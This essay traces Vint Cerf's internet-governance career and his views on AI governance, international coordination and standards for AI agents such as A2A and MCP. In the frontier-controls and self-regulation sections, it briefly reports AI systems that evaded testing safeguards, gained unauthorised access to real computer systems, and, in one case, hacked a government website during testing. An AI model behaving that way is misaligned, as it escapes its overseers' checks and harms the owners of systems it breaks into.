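# How Vint Cerf applies the lessons of internet governance to AI

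## Cerf's experience of governing the internet

Vint Cerf, born in 1943, is an American computer scientist who, with Robert Kahn, designed TCP/IP, the shared rules that let separate computer networks exchange data and form the internet. He later chaired the board of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. From 2022 he chaired the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum on internet policy. He now draws on that experience when he argues about who should take part in governing artificial intelligence, what to standardise, and who should answer for what AI systems do. His views come from the internet's history, in which a research project grew into a worldwide network before governments had agreed who should run it.

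### The internet's bodies and who decides in them

Under TCP/IP, a computer cuts a message into small packets and labels each with its destination's numerical address. The networks in between pass the packets along, and the receiving computer puts them back in order and requests any that are missing. In 2006, Cerf said in Elon University's *An interview transcript from the first Internet Governance Forum* that the designers wanted every computer to be able to reach every other, whether its own network ran over radio, satellite or telephone wire. They left the applications unspecified because the network only had to carry packets, so no central authority has to approve a new service. Each operator runs its own network as it likes, provided it follows the common rules where it connects to the others.

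The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes those rules and the many standards that build on them. Anyone may join its work, and participants speak for themselves, not for a company or a country. They seek rough consensus instead of voting. David Clark, an early architect of the internet, said in 1992, "We reject kings, presidents and voting." The IETF's standards are voluntary, so one succeeds only if the makers of equipment and software adopt it.

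The Domain Name System (DNS) is a distributed directory that links the names people use to the numbers computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists all top-level domains, such as .org or .de, and the servers that hold the records for each. A separate registry manages each top-level domain, and registrars sell names within it to the public.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, was founded in 1998 and coordinates the top of this system. It manages the root zone and allocates large blocks of addresses to five Regional Internet Registries, which pass them on to internet service providers. It also keeps the registers of technical values that IETF standards require. Businesses, engineers and users develop its policies, its board of directors decides on them, and governments give advice through a committee. ICANN's authority over registries rests on private contracts,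 but until 2016 the United States government held the contract for the central functions, which gave it a veto.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has met every year since 2006. Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss internet policy there on equal terms, but they make no binding decisions.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, describes internet governance as distributed governance, in which different organisations took on different functions and common standards and coordination tied them together. It is usually called the multistakeholder model, because governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, not governments alone. In a keynote speech that the Internet Governance Project (2024) published, the speaker, who wrote a book on ICANN and the US government, traces the word to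 UN summits of the 1990s. The name came later than the institutions, and the founders of ICANN and the regional registries never used it; they often spoke of "privatization". The speaker objects that the label hides the question of who decides. The objection is fair, because the label covers both ICANN, where people outside government make policy that registries must follow, and the IGF, where the same kinds of people only talk.

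### Chairing ICANN, 2000 to 2007

Cerf joined ICANN's board in November 1999, became chairman in November 2000 and left in November 2007, according to the board's farewell resolution, *Thanks to Vint Cerf* (2007). Term limits ended his tenure. According to ICANN's biography of him, the Protocol Supporting Organization, ICANN's branch for technical standards, first selected him, and a nominating committee chose him for two more terms.

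When Cerf arrived, many people doubted that ICANN would survive. In 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. The reforms of those years weakened ICANN's claim to be open. Anyone could still take part in its discussions, but ICANN abolished the global online elections through which ordinary internet users had chosen some of its directors. Ermert (2007), in *Change of leadership at ICANN as Cerf makes way for IP expert*, counts this among the turbulent episodes of Cerf's chairmanship.

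A larger challenge came from outside in December 2003, when the UN opened the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva, with a second meeting to follow in Tunis in 2005. Many delegates took the internet as the model for an information society and asked who was in charge of it. Cerf recalled in his 2014 column *The Internet Governance Ecosystem* that the diplomats found it hard to accept that many organisations ran the internet together, with no central authority. They turned their attention to ICANN, which came closest to being one.

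China, Brazil and other developing countries wanted to replace ICANN with a body closer to the UN, over which governments would have more control. The Associated Press (2007) reported that their grievances included the American veto and the restriction of domain names to Latin letters, which critics compared to making every English speaker type in Chinese. By the time of the Tunis meeting, the European Union had joined the calls to end American oversight. According to the Internet Governance Project keynote, the complaints rested on a claim that, in principle, only sovereign states could properly decide public policy on the internet, not a private body such as ICANN.

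Cerf opposed the takeover and met heads of state and senior ministers to tell them no, while ICANN worked with American diplomats to resist it. Paul Twomey, then ICANN's chief executive, told the Associated Press that much of the opposition rested on ignorance of how the internet worked, which Cerf could correct with authority because he had helped to invent it. Twomey was partly right, since a government that took over ICANN would not have gained control of the internet. ICANN ran neither the networks nor the content on them. But no technical explanation could answer the objection to the veto. The keynote's speaker, who favours self-governance by the internet community, calls unilateral American control "a massive deviation from the intended model". When Cerf defended ICANN against a takeover by the world's governments, he was also, for the time being, defending its dependence on the American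 government.

The summit ended in a compromise in which ICANN survived and governments created the IGF to continue the debate. They also defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Many in the internet community welcomed this as recognition of their role. The keynote's speaker sees it as a concession, since governments interpreted their own "respective role" as authority over public policy, and the dispute continued for another ten years.

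Cerf gave his 2006 interview in Athens at the first IGF, while he was still ICANN's chairman. As an engineer, he was pleased that the network worked as its designers had said it would. Its economic and social effects had by then brought more than 1,200 people to a meeting about how to govern it, and he found that "both satisfying and scary". He worried that without good frameworks for its further evolution, the internet might develop in a less beneficial direction. Despite the fight over ICANN, he thought the internet needed some governing. He also accepted one of the critics' complaints, and said that ICANN was "deep in the midst" of adapting the DNS to other languages. That work was only beginning to produce results when he stepped down a year later.

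### The web of commitments

The argument over American control returned in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Brazil's president told the UN General Assembly that the UN must lead in regulating how states use communications technologies, and Russian politicians wanted a state-based body to allocate the internet's names and numbers. ICANN's president, Fadi Chehadé, set up several strategy panels and asked Cerf to chair the one on ICANN's place among the internet's institutions. The panel's report of February 2014, *ICANN's Role in the Internet Governance Ecosystem* (Cerf, Akplogan and colleagues, 2014), is the fullest account of what Cerf learned from his years in internet governance. The panel considered giving the main role to an intergovernmental body such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, but judged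 the multistakeholder model "by far preferable".

The panel's main proposal was a "web of affirmations of commitments", which Cerf shortened in his column to a Web of Commitments. The panel had noticed that the internet's institutions depended heavily on one another but had put few of their obligations in writing. It proposed that they do so in agreements between two or more institutions. For example, the IETF specifies technical values and ICANN keeps the registers of them. In an affirmation, each would recognise the other's responsibility and promise to carry out its own. If the IETF thought ICANN was failing, it would first use the remedies in the text. If those failed, it could turn to an accountability panel whose members and procedures both sides had agreed in advance. ICANN would make similar agreements with other bodies, and they with each other. The panel recommended one common text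 for governments, so that ICANN would treat them all alike.

The web of agreements differs from a treaty, in which states negotiate a single text, bind themselves under international law, and usually must all renegotiate to change it. Companies and non-profit bodies can join the web in their own right, each promises only what falls within its own work, and two of them can revise their agreement without affecting the rest. The web also differs from a regulator, which has legal power to inspect and fine firms whether or not they consent, because nobody in the web has power over an organisation that has not signed. Cerf and colleagues considered this looseness a strength because the structure would have "no central point of brittle control" that could fail or fall into the wrong hands.

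It is also a weakness when someone has a reason to stay out. The internet's institutions rarely have one, because a network that ignores the common standards cuts itself off from everyone else. The proposal relies on that mutual need, and the panel's summary includes no penalty for an adverse finding. ALAC, the committee that speaks for individual users within ICANN, strongly supported the report and called accountability panels "a potential way" to globalise accountability. Cerf wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the parties could bring the web about.

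The panel did not mean the web to replace governments, which it described as having a "uniquely important role" because they make rules in the public interest and give law enforcement, competition and consumer protection agencies their mandates. It wanted each decision to be made by the least centralised body able to make it effectively. It also thought ICANN should keep to its narrow job and be ready for a time when it was no longer needed.

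### The Leadership Panel

Cerf's most recent post in internet governance carried less power than his first. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) does not make decisions, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres created the IGF Leadership Panel in 2022 to give the forum more weight among people who do. Global Issues' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022) lists the ten people Guterres appointed that August for a two-year term. Besides Cerf, they included the Filipino-American journalist Maria Ressa, the former Estonian president Toomas Hendrik Ilves, and the Chinese public policy scholar Lan Xue.

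The terms of reference reserve two seats for governments, at the level of minister or above. Companies, the technical community and civil society have two seats each, and two more go to prominent people from outside those groups. Five officials sit on the panel because of their posts: representatives of the previous, current and next host countries, the chair of the committee that plans the forum's programme, and the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Stakeholder groups nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General chooses. The members then elect their chair.

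The IGF Leadership Panel advises on the forum's strategy, promotes its work, helps to raise money for it and carries its conclusions to other decision-makers. The panel cannot bind a government or a company, and it does not run the IGF, whose annual programme remains the planning committee's responsibility. The panel's influence, including that of its later proposals on AI, depends on its members' standing and on whether anyone acts on their advice. Money has been a constant concern. The panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) recorded more than $500,000 from private donors that year, a significant increase, and recommended a budget of about $3 million a year for the forum's secretariat.

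The same document contains a short history of the internet, in which the panel found "the evolution of institutions created as the need for them became apparent" most notable. Graduate students formed an informal Network Working Group because the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, needed common protocols. A board to oversee the design followed, then the IETF to write standards. As the number of users grew, the regional registries took over assigning addresses. One man, Jon Postel, was responsible for names and numbers for years before ICANN took over. Cerf's earlier panel had summed up the same history as "form follows function", and added that several bodies had closed or merged once their work was done.

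The pattern is real, but events fit it less neatly than the accounts suggest. Governments created the IGF at a UN summit after a dispute, though the Leadership Panel counts it as another product of bottom-up institution-building. ICANN, by Cerf's own account, began with a White House initiative. The United States had planned to give up control of it by September 2000 but did not do so until October 2016. The keynote's speaker also points out that ICANN had an advantage few new institutions can expect, because domain names were a new kind of resource and no government except the American one had any authority over them to lose.

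### Authority and interests

Few people have as much first-hand knowledge of internet protocols and institutions as Cerf, but he says he is not an AI expert. His judgement therefore carries more weight on how rival organisations come to cooperate and what a technical standard can achieve than on what AI models can do or how dangerous they may become.

Cerf also worked for two decades at Google, which has a large stake in how the internet and AI are governed. It hired him in 2005 as chief internet evangelist, with the rank of vice president, and he stayed until July 2026 (CircleID, *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google*). He was therefore a Google executive during his last two years as ICANN's unpaid chairman. In its farewell resolution, the ICANN board thanked Google and his previous employer, the telephone company MCI, for paying for most of his ICANN travel. Google develops AI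 systems, and a model of governance that includes companies alongside governments suits it better than one in which governments decide alone. Cerf favored that model before he joined Google, since he was already defending ICANN in 2003, though MCI was also in the internet business. He is still not a disinterested observer, because within weeks of retiring from Google he had joined a project to give AI agents a lasting identity (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*).

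## Bringing countries and stakeholders together

From 2023 to 2025, Cerf and the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum argued that the UN should build on the forum instead of creating new bodies beside it. They made this case around the time UN member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI and was adopted in September 2024. The UN has since created two new bodies for AI, and more than 30 countries have asked UN members to consider another.

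### The case for building on the IGF

In July 2023, Cerf proposed on behalf of the IGF Leadership Panel that the IGF become "more output oriented" (Cerf, 2023, *Opening statement at IGF Leadership Panel press conference*). He called it the best vehicle for considering what the Compact would involve because it had 18 years' experience of multistakeholder work. In March 2024, speaking for the panel and the committee that plans the IGF's programme, he told a UN consultation that the IGF would be "an ideal instrument" for tracking whether countries carried out the Compact (Cerf, 2024). That August, he said the two groups were ready to adapt the IGF's reporting to follow the Compact, recommend where an issue might be resolved and, in some cases, suggest how (Cerf, 2024).

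At the 2025 forum in Norway, Cerf said he strongly believed in a larger role for the national, regional and youth forums that discuss internet policy closer to home (IGF, 2025). He noted that local organisers had started these forums and that the forums existed independently of the global meeting.

The IGF Leadership Panel's 2025 report proposed using local forums, which by then numbered 176, to consult people about AI. The forums could call for papers, hold regional consultations, pass what they learned to global discussions and help their own governments prepare policy. The panel sought about $3 million a year, partly from the UN's regular budget, but this was for the whole secretariat, with nothing set aside for this work. Policymakers could learn from such a consultation how an AI system fails in a language or public service that its developers know little about, but the consultation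 could not test a model or oblige a developer to change one.

The panel admitted that few people could tell how the IGF's discussions influenced policy, and that the volume of documents made it hard to find anything to act on. Maria Ressa, the panel's vice-chair, was blunter, recalling a joke from Southeast Asia about a regional body that was "NATO", short for "no action, talk only". The panel wanted meetings to end in measurable recommendations, with a session each year to check on progress. Lan Xue, the Chinese policy scholar on the panel, suggested briefs of five to eight pages that would separate points of consensus from points in dispute and appear in time for decisions elsewhere in the UN.

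Cost was part of the argument against parallel UN processes. The panel wrote that underrepresented regions could not afford to take part in many similar initiatives. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the panel, said in Norway that the UN's finances left little room for additional bodies.

Cerf and Gill had made a broader case in a joint newspaper article in October 2023, which the panel reprinted in its report. They wrote that the IGF, ICANN and the IETF should continue to lead internet governance as new challenges emerged, including powerful AI models, and that the "moat" around these bodies' apolitical structure was a safeguard the world needed to keep. They did not propose that the three bodies should govern AI. Calling ICANN apolitical is also generous, since governments had fought over it for more than a decade.

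Bertrand de La Chapelle, who has taken part in the IGF since its early days, saw a danger in drawing the forum closer to the UN. He told the panel in Norway that an international organisation can need four or five years to take up a new subject, because its members must first agree to put it on the agenda. The IGF can do so at once and let people outside government speak, but it would lose that advantage if it adopted normal UN procedures. Lise Fuhr, a panel member, agreed that the IGF should remain a place for experiment but wanted it to measure its progress.

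In December 2025 member states concluded WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the summit that created the IGF, and made the IGF a permanent UN forum, as the panel had asked. Permanence alone does not resolve de La Chapelle's larger complaint that a lack of money and focus held the IGF back. He compared it to a car with all its parts in place that still went at 40 kilometres an hour.

### The UN's new bodies for AI

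By then the UN was already setting up separate institutions for AI, as the Compact had called for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments but does not make rules. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Ressa, from Cerf's panel. The scientific panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The scientists said that good AI policy depends on evidence, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may miss its chance to intervene. Bengio added that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

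The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva a few days later. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society took part, as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) had announced. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global mechanism to ensure that AI benefits everyone. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation, but it reports only appeals as results and mentions no commitments.

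The Leadership Panel's warning about duplication applies much more to the Global Dialogue than to the scientific panel. The scientific panel had 40 experts spend three months on an assessment, which is work the IGF was never designed to do. The Global Dialogue looks a good deal like the IGF, since the same kinds of people meet under the UN to talk. It provides two days devoted entirely to AI, but a small country that wants to be heard now has one more meeting to attend.

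Neither body can overcome the reluctance of the United States. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged that this September 2025 appeal for international limits was unlikely to lead to concrete governance, largely because of American opposition. Brookings' briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that relations between the two leading AI powers had become a further obstacle. During Cerf's years at ICANN, other governments wanted the United States to give up its special authority over the internet's names and numbers, whereas they now want it to join them in governing AI.

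### Fragmentation

Cerf's panel also wanted countries to talk because it feared the internet would split into parts that no longer worked together. In *The Internet We Want*, a September 2024 paper on the qualities the internet should have, the IGF Leadership Panel warned of fragmentation at the technical, content and governance layers. Technical fragmentation would stop networks from exchanging data, for example because they used incompatible protocols. Content fragmentation leaves the networks connected but means people in different places can reach different material, as when a government blocks a website. Governance fragments when countries adopt conflicting rules, such as laws on where companies must store data.

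The paper also sets out the principle that problems should be dealt with at the layer closest to them. For example, a shopping site and its operators should handle fraud on that site. Changing how the internet carries packets would disrupt everyone else, and the fraudster could just open another site. The panel applied this principle to encryption, asking governments and companies to leave alone the protocols that keep communications confidential.

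In its 2025 report, the panel asked how to achieve coherence "while respecting legitimate variations in national and regional approaches", but it did not say which variations were legitimate. The principle of the closest layer is part of an answer, because countries can disagree about online content or consumer protection without changing the protocols they share.

All of this concerned the internet, and Cerf has said little about AI laws that differ between countries. His comments on AI policy have more often been about what the rules should cover or who should help write them. In Constellation Research's *Vint Cerf on AI, critical thinking, the internet's future* (2025), for example, he suggested bringing in sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists.

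AI laws have diverged. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes incompatible rules in the EU, China, US states and dozens of other countries, and argues for working with this fragmentation rather than treating it as a failure. Fortune (2025) counted roughly 100 state laws and proposed rules on AI in the United States alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to roll back this patchwork and give the federal government oversight.

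State rules still differ, for example on incident reporting, though Cerf has not used this example himself. From January 2027, New York will require large developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that operates in both states must deal with two sets of forms and two authorities, but it can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and its model works the same in either state. By contrast, two networks with incompatible protocols cannot exchange messages at all. Conflicting AI laws can do real harm, especially if one country requires what another forbids, but the internet's experience of technical fragmentation is a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

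### Where states need common rules

At a June 2025 workshop that Cerf joined online, the internet governance scholar William Drake warned that a new technology does not automatically create a demand for international rules (IGF, *Bridging Internet and AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). Telephone networks did create one, because they had to connect, avoid interfering with one another and follow standards that let calls pass between them. Even governments with very different aims therefore had a reason to negotiate. Drake asked which parts of AI "absolutely require" that kind of coordination, and thought the answer was far from clear.

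Under Cerf's test, countries can settle many questions about AI separately. A chatbot in France and another in Japan both work even if the two countries regulate them differently, and each country can decide for itself how a hospital or an employer may use AI. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic who served on ICANN's board with Cerf, made a compatible point at the same workshop. He said governments could extend their existing rules for medical devices and for what public bodies may buy to cover AI, instead of starting afresh. He also warned that a rule general enough to cover all AI might suit chatbots but obstruct research on proteins. Pisanty's advice is much the same as the Leadership Panel's principle of the closest layer, though neither man mentioned it.

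Dangers that cross borders are better candidates for common rules. If a model developed in one country can break into computers in another, the second country has an interest in how the first tests it. But the incentives are weaker than they were for telephones. Refusing the common telephone standards cut a state off from everyone else, whereas not requiring safety testing may help a state's AI industry grow faster and leave others to bear part of the risk. Some governments may therefore have no reason to accept a rule even if it is needed.

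Cerf spoke after Drake but did not answer him directly. Drake expected little from the UN. The G77, a large bloc of developing countries, and China wanted binding commitments on AI, but he could not see what kind of binding agreement the UN might negotiate in the near term. He also observed that governments had stopped talking about safety and started talking about innovation and investment.

### The call for frontier controls

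Fifteen months later, many of them were talking about safety again. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call for stronger control of frontier AI, the most capable models. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Within days, the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but the United States and China were not among them. By mid-October, Komaitis reported more than 30.

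The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating a new international institution. The institution would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability.

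Komaitis supports the testing and the shared standards but doubts the need for the institution. He argues that governments lack people who can examine frontier models, so they risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence regulation requires. He says a global body would not solve this problem, and proposes that countries and regions build their own expertise, mainly in AI safety and evaluation institutes, and then connect it.

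His precedent comes from internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread itself from computer to computer, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the people running the affected networks had no way to coordinate a response. The CERT Coordination Center followed, and other response teams formed around particular networks, industries and countries without CERT becoming a world authority on security. From 1990 the teams exchanged information through a forum called FIRST. They had good reason to cooperate, since a weakness that one team discovered could affect thousands of other networks. Drake was looking for this kind of need, and AI systems that find and exploit such weaknesses make that need more pressing.

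Komaitis wants AI evaluations in London and Nairobi to be comparable. A researcher in Nairobi might notice problems with language or public services that Silicon Valley had missed. The institutes would need common methods, secure ways to share sensitive findings, and accreditation to show they could handle powerful models safely. The arrangement partly resembles Cerf's web of commitments, in which separate organisations would also have worked together without a central authority. Komaitis wants to prevent any single actor from controlling the knowledge on which governance depends, whereas the IGF aims to give everyone an equal seat.

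The difficulty is getting access to the models. A security team can usually inspect the network it protects because it works for the organisation that runs it. An AI institute has to obtain the model from a company, and a network of institutes can't force the company to provide it. Komaitis includes controlled access to models among his requirements, but governments would probably have to compel it, most importantly those of the United States and China. Testing institutes also couldn't summon heads of government when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, a job the signatories had in mind for their new body. A small institution could do that job alongside Komaitis's network, and the call doesn't commit anyone to anything larger.

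### Why companies would accept limits

At the 2025 workshop, Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google, Meta and their Chinese counterparts would "agree to limit themselves in some way", help pay for such an arrangement, and sit down with customers and possible competitors. He said domain-name companies had done so because they feared that the US government would otherwise impose strong competition rules, and they preferred to work something out with civil society and the technical community.

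Cerf replied that regulation should focus on the risk to users, and that potential liability would be an important influence on what providers did. This answers only part of Pisanty's question. It reasonably explains why a company might take more care over its products, but a company worried about lawsuits can improve its testing without joining or paying for a common body. Liability also depends on courts and legislatures, so the pressure would come from governments, as it did with domain names.

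Others at the workshop were divided. A participant who works on web standards pointed out that AI companies have an interest in keeping the web healthy because they need it for material and to reach customers. Andrew Campling, who follows internet standards, thought social media was a closer parallel to AI than the internet was. He said a few dominant social media firms had shown little interest in multistakeholder work unless it made them money, and he would have started with a legal duty of care.

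Events in 2026 have mostly supported Pisanty's reading of the domain-name precedent. In July, *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026) discussed Google's proposal for an industry-run frontier AI regulator supervised by a federal agency, modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. In late September, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI firms signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported heavy pressure from the public and lawmakers, days after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing.

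The Paris Call of November brought governments and companies together. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call among the efforts it builds on, and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacked effective enforcement.

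AI companies have therefore agreed to take part, under the kind of pressure Pisanty described, but they have accepted weaker commitments than the domain-name firms did. A registry that breaks ICANN's rules can lose the contract its business depends on, while a company that breaks a morally binding accord risks mainly its reputation.

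## Choosing what to standardise

Companies that resist limits on their AI models may still want common technical standards, because customers get more from a product that works with other firms' products. Cerf expects companies to want such standards for AI agents, which take actions for a user, such as buying or booking. He was slow to accept that AI was ready for standards, and he has never asked for the models themselves to be standardised.

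### From Riyadh to the agent protocols

Cerf was cautious at first about standardising AI. "I don't think we're at a place where standardization is our friend yet," he said at a December 2024 workshop in Riyadh (IGF, *From Internet Openness to AI Openness*, 2024). Large models worked very differently from one another, and their developers mostly kept the training material, the design and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to themselves. He warned against forcing onto AI what had made the internet useful, and said the two were "not the same thing". Speakers at a workshop the next year credited him with calling them "two different beasts", but that phrase came from Luca Belli, who moderated in Riyadh.

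Cerf made one exception, for the meaning of messages between agents. People often misunderstand each other in ordinary language, and he worried that agents using it would do the same, with "possibly bad outcomes".

Six months later, at the IGF workshop in Lillestrøm, Norway, he could point to two new protocols as examples, A2A and MCP, which were enabling agents from different developers to work together. Google, then his employer, had published A2A that April, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

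By September 2025 Cerf wanted to standardise much more. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he and Mallik Tatipamula, a chief technology officer at the telecoms company Ericsson, proposed an "IETF for AI", neutral registries for the identifiers of models and agents, and stable interfaces between models, the agents that use them and the applications people see. Developers could still change what lay behind each interface, as engineers do on the internet.

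On 30 June 2026, a week before he retired from Google, Cerf told a conference that agents from many sources would "force composability", the ability to combine separately built parts, and would require standards, according to a TechCrunch account carried in Ammon News' *The ‘Father of the Internet’ is finally retiring* (2026). In an interview that October, summarised in InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026), he again said he wanted common standards for agents from different developers. His shift from "not yet" to a firm prediction is smaller than it seems, because he had made an exception for agents from the start. But agents can now spend money and make deals, so a misunderstanding between them can do more harm.

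### How TCP/IP beat OSI

Cerf's confidence comes in large part from the way TCP/IP spread. The protocols required little of the networks they connected, because a gateway, a computer attached to two networks, could pass packets between them.

The main rival to TCP/IP was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a seven-layer set of standards that the International Organization for Standardization began to develop in the late 1970s. Governments favoured it, and from 1990 the United States required federal agencies to buy network products that followed it. By then TCP/IP was already in use on the Arpanet, which had switched to it in 1983, and at many universities, which received it with their Unix operating systems. In 1993 the American standards agency, NIST, set up a panel to review the requirement. The panel recommended letting agencies choose TCP/IP as well, and the government dropped the requirement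 in 1995.

Cerf and Tatipamula say TCP/IP succeeded because it was lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy. Cerf expects agent standards to succeed for the same reasons. According to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, he thinks any that win will do so because they work, not because of politics.

History supports about half of this. OSI's failure shows that a government order cannot rescue a standard few people use. But TCP/IP had government help too. The US Defense Department paid for its development and ordered the Arpanet to adopt it, so its first large group of users had no choice. NIST has been less forceful with AI agents, and in early 2026 it began an initiative to promote industry-led open protocols.

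### Where agents differ from networks

Agents resemble the separate networks of the 1970s in some ways. Different organisations build them to different internal designs, and an agent that plans trips is more useful if it can deal with a hotel's agent. Nobody can make all these organisations use one model, so a standard has to cover only what passes between agents, as TCP/IP did with networks.

But agents are much less predictable than routers, the machines that direct packets. A router follows fixed rules, while an agent may respond differently if it receives the same message twice. Cerf and Tatipamula want an AI equivalent of the way TCP resends missing packets. Resending a packet does no harm because the receiver discards duplicates, but an agent that repeats an order may buy the same thing twice. Payment systems avoid this by giving each request a unique number, so that the receiver can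 recognise a repeat. Agents would need something similar for every action that is hard to undo.

An agent can also create other agents. A travel assistant might divide a trip among several temporary agents, and the hotel would then be dealing with one that did not exist a minute earlier. This is partly a problem of identity, which Cerf took up after leaving Google.

The most important difference for standards is that Cerf now wants agents to agree on what their messages mean, which TCP/IP left to the computers at each end. The internet is therefore good evidence that independent systems can adopt a common format, but weak evidence that they can agree on meaning.

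### What A2A and MCP do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in late 2024. To make a calendar available to AI systems, a developer puts a small program called an MCP server in front of it. The server lists its tools, such as "create event", with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it needs, such as a date and a time. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result. Any application that supports MCP can use the same server, so developers don't need to write a new connection for each one.

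A2A (Agent2Agent) connects one agent to another. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a hotel room on Friday for no more than €150. The assistant reads the hotel agent's "agent card", a file that lists the agent's skills, its web address and how to log in. It then sends a message that opens a task. The hotel's agent can report that it is working, needs more information, has finished or has failed, and it sends back any result. Neither agent has to reveal its model, memory or tools. A2A gets around the obstacle Cerf described in Riyadh because companies can connect their systems while keeping the insides secret.

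In Lillestrøm, Cerf said agents needed confidence that "the semantics are matched", and described MCP as giving AI systems a concept of the world in which they operate. Both protocols do less than this suggests. Each standardises the form of a message and some of its terms, such as whether a task has finished, but the instruction itself can be ordinary text. In the hotel example, every message could follow A2A and the user could still pay for the wrong thing. The assistant may use "book" to mean a reservation that the user can cancel, while the hotel's agent takes it to mean an immediate payment with no refund. They may also disagree about whether €150 includes tax.

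### The telephone game

Cerf usually illustrates this with the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and the last one announces something different. He used the comparison in Lillestrøm and again in June 2026, when he called the thought of agents doing this in natural language "kind of terrifying".

A long chain of agents can distort an instruction even if each agent is fairly reliable. Suppose, as a hypothetical example that is not Cerf's, that each hand-off preserves the meaning 95% of the time, mistakes occur independently, and nobody corrects them. The instruction would then have about a 60% chance of surviving ten hand-offs (0.95¹⁰). If each hand-off were 99% reliable, the chance would be about 90%.

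One way to get from 95% to 99% would be for each agent to confirm an instruction before acting, if this caught four out of five mistakes. The hotel's agent would have to state what it was about to do, such as charge €150 today with no refund, rather than repeat the same words, because both agents can say "book" and mean different things. Constellation Research's *The Human Edge in an Age of Agentic AI* reports that Cerf wants precise, task-oriented languages that define the action an agent requests and confirm which actions another has completed.

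It would also help to have the computers at the two ends do the checking, as the internet does. The last agent in a chain could show the proposed purchase to the user's own assistant before paying. That one check could catch a mistake from any of the ten hand-offs.

Other speakers on the June 2026 panel thought natural language might be enough. There is a good case for this, because language models can respond to an unclear request with a question and can handle requests that no standards committee foresaw. Precise languages for agents also have a discouraging history. In the late 1990s an industry group, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, defined one with about twenty kinds of message, such as "request", "agree" and "refuse". The definitions relied partly on what an agent believed and intended, which outsiders could not check, and the language found little commercial use.

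Cerf's argument is strongest where an agent commits its user to something. People negotiate in ordinary language and then put the price, the date and the right to cancel into a contract, and agents could do the same. The hotel industry could define "book" without waiting for banks or hospitals to agree on their own terms. A standard vocabulary for all of AI would be far harder to write, and Cerf has not shown that agents need one.

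Different trades and countries might still use different terms. Yik Chan Chin had worked on AI interoperability at the IGF for two years and found it extremely difficult. In Riyadh, Chin said that systems need not become uniform if some mechanism makes them compatible. For agents, that mechanism could be software that translates between vocabularies. But each translation is another hand-off, so a few widely shared terms would be safer than many translators.

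### Who writes the standards

Roxana Radu, a scholar of internet governance, told the Lillestrøm workshop that AI companies seemed to prefer unilateral standards, with each company setting its own through the programming interface that other software uses to connect to its models. Radu contrasted this with the internet's openly negotiated standards. MCP and A2A support Radu's point, since each was written by a single company, which then invited others to join.

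Drake, who had asked which parts of AI really needed international coordination, did not expect American and Chinese firms to join an "AI engineering task force" and "hum their support" for voluntary standards. He was alluding to the IETF, whose participants sometimes hum to show how much agreement there is in a room. Drake thought openness and neutrality did not fit the companies' immediate need for profit.

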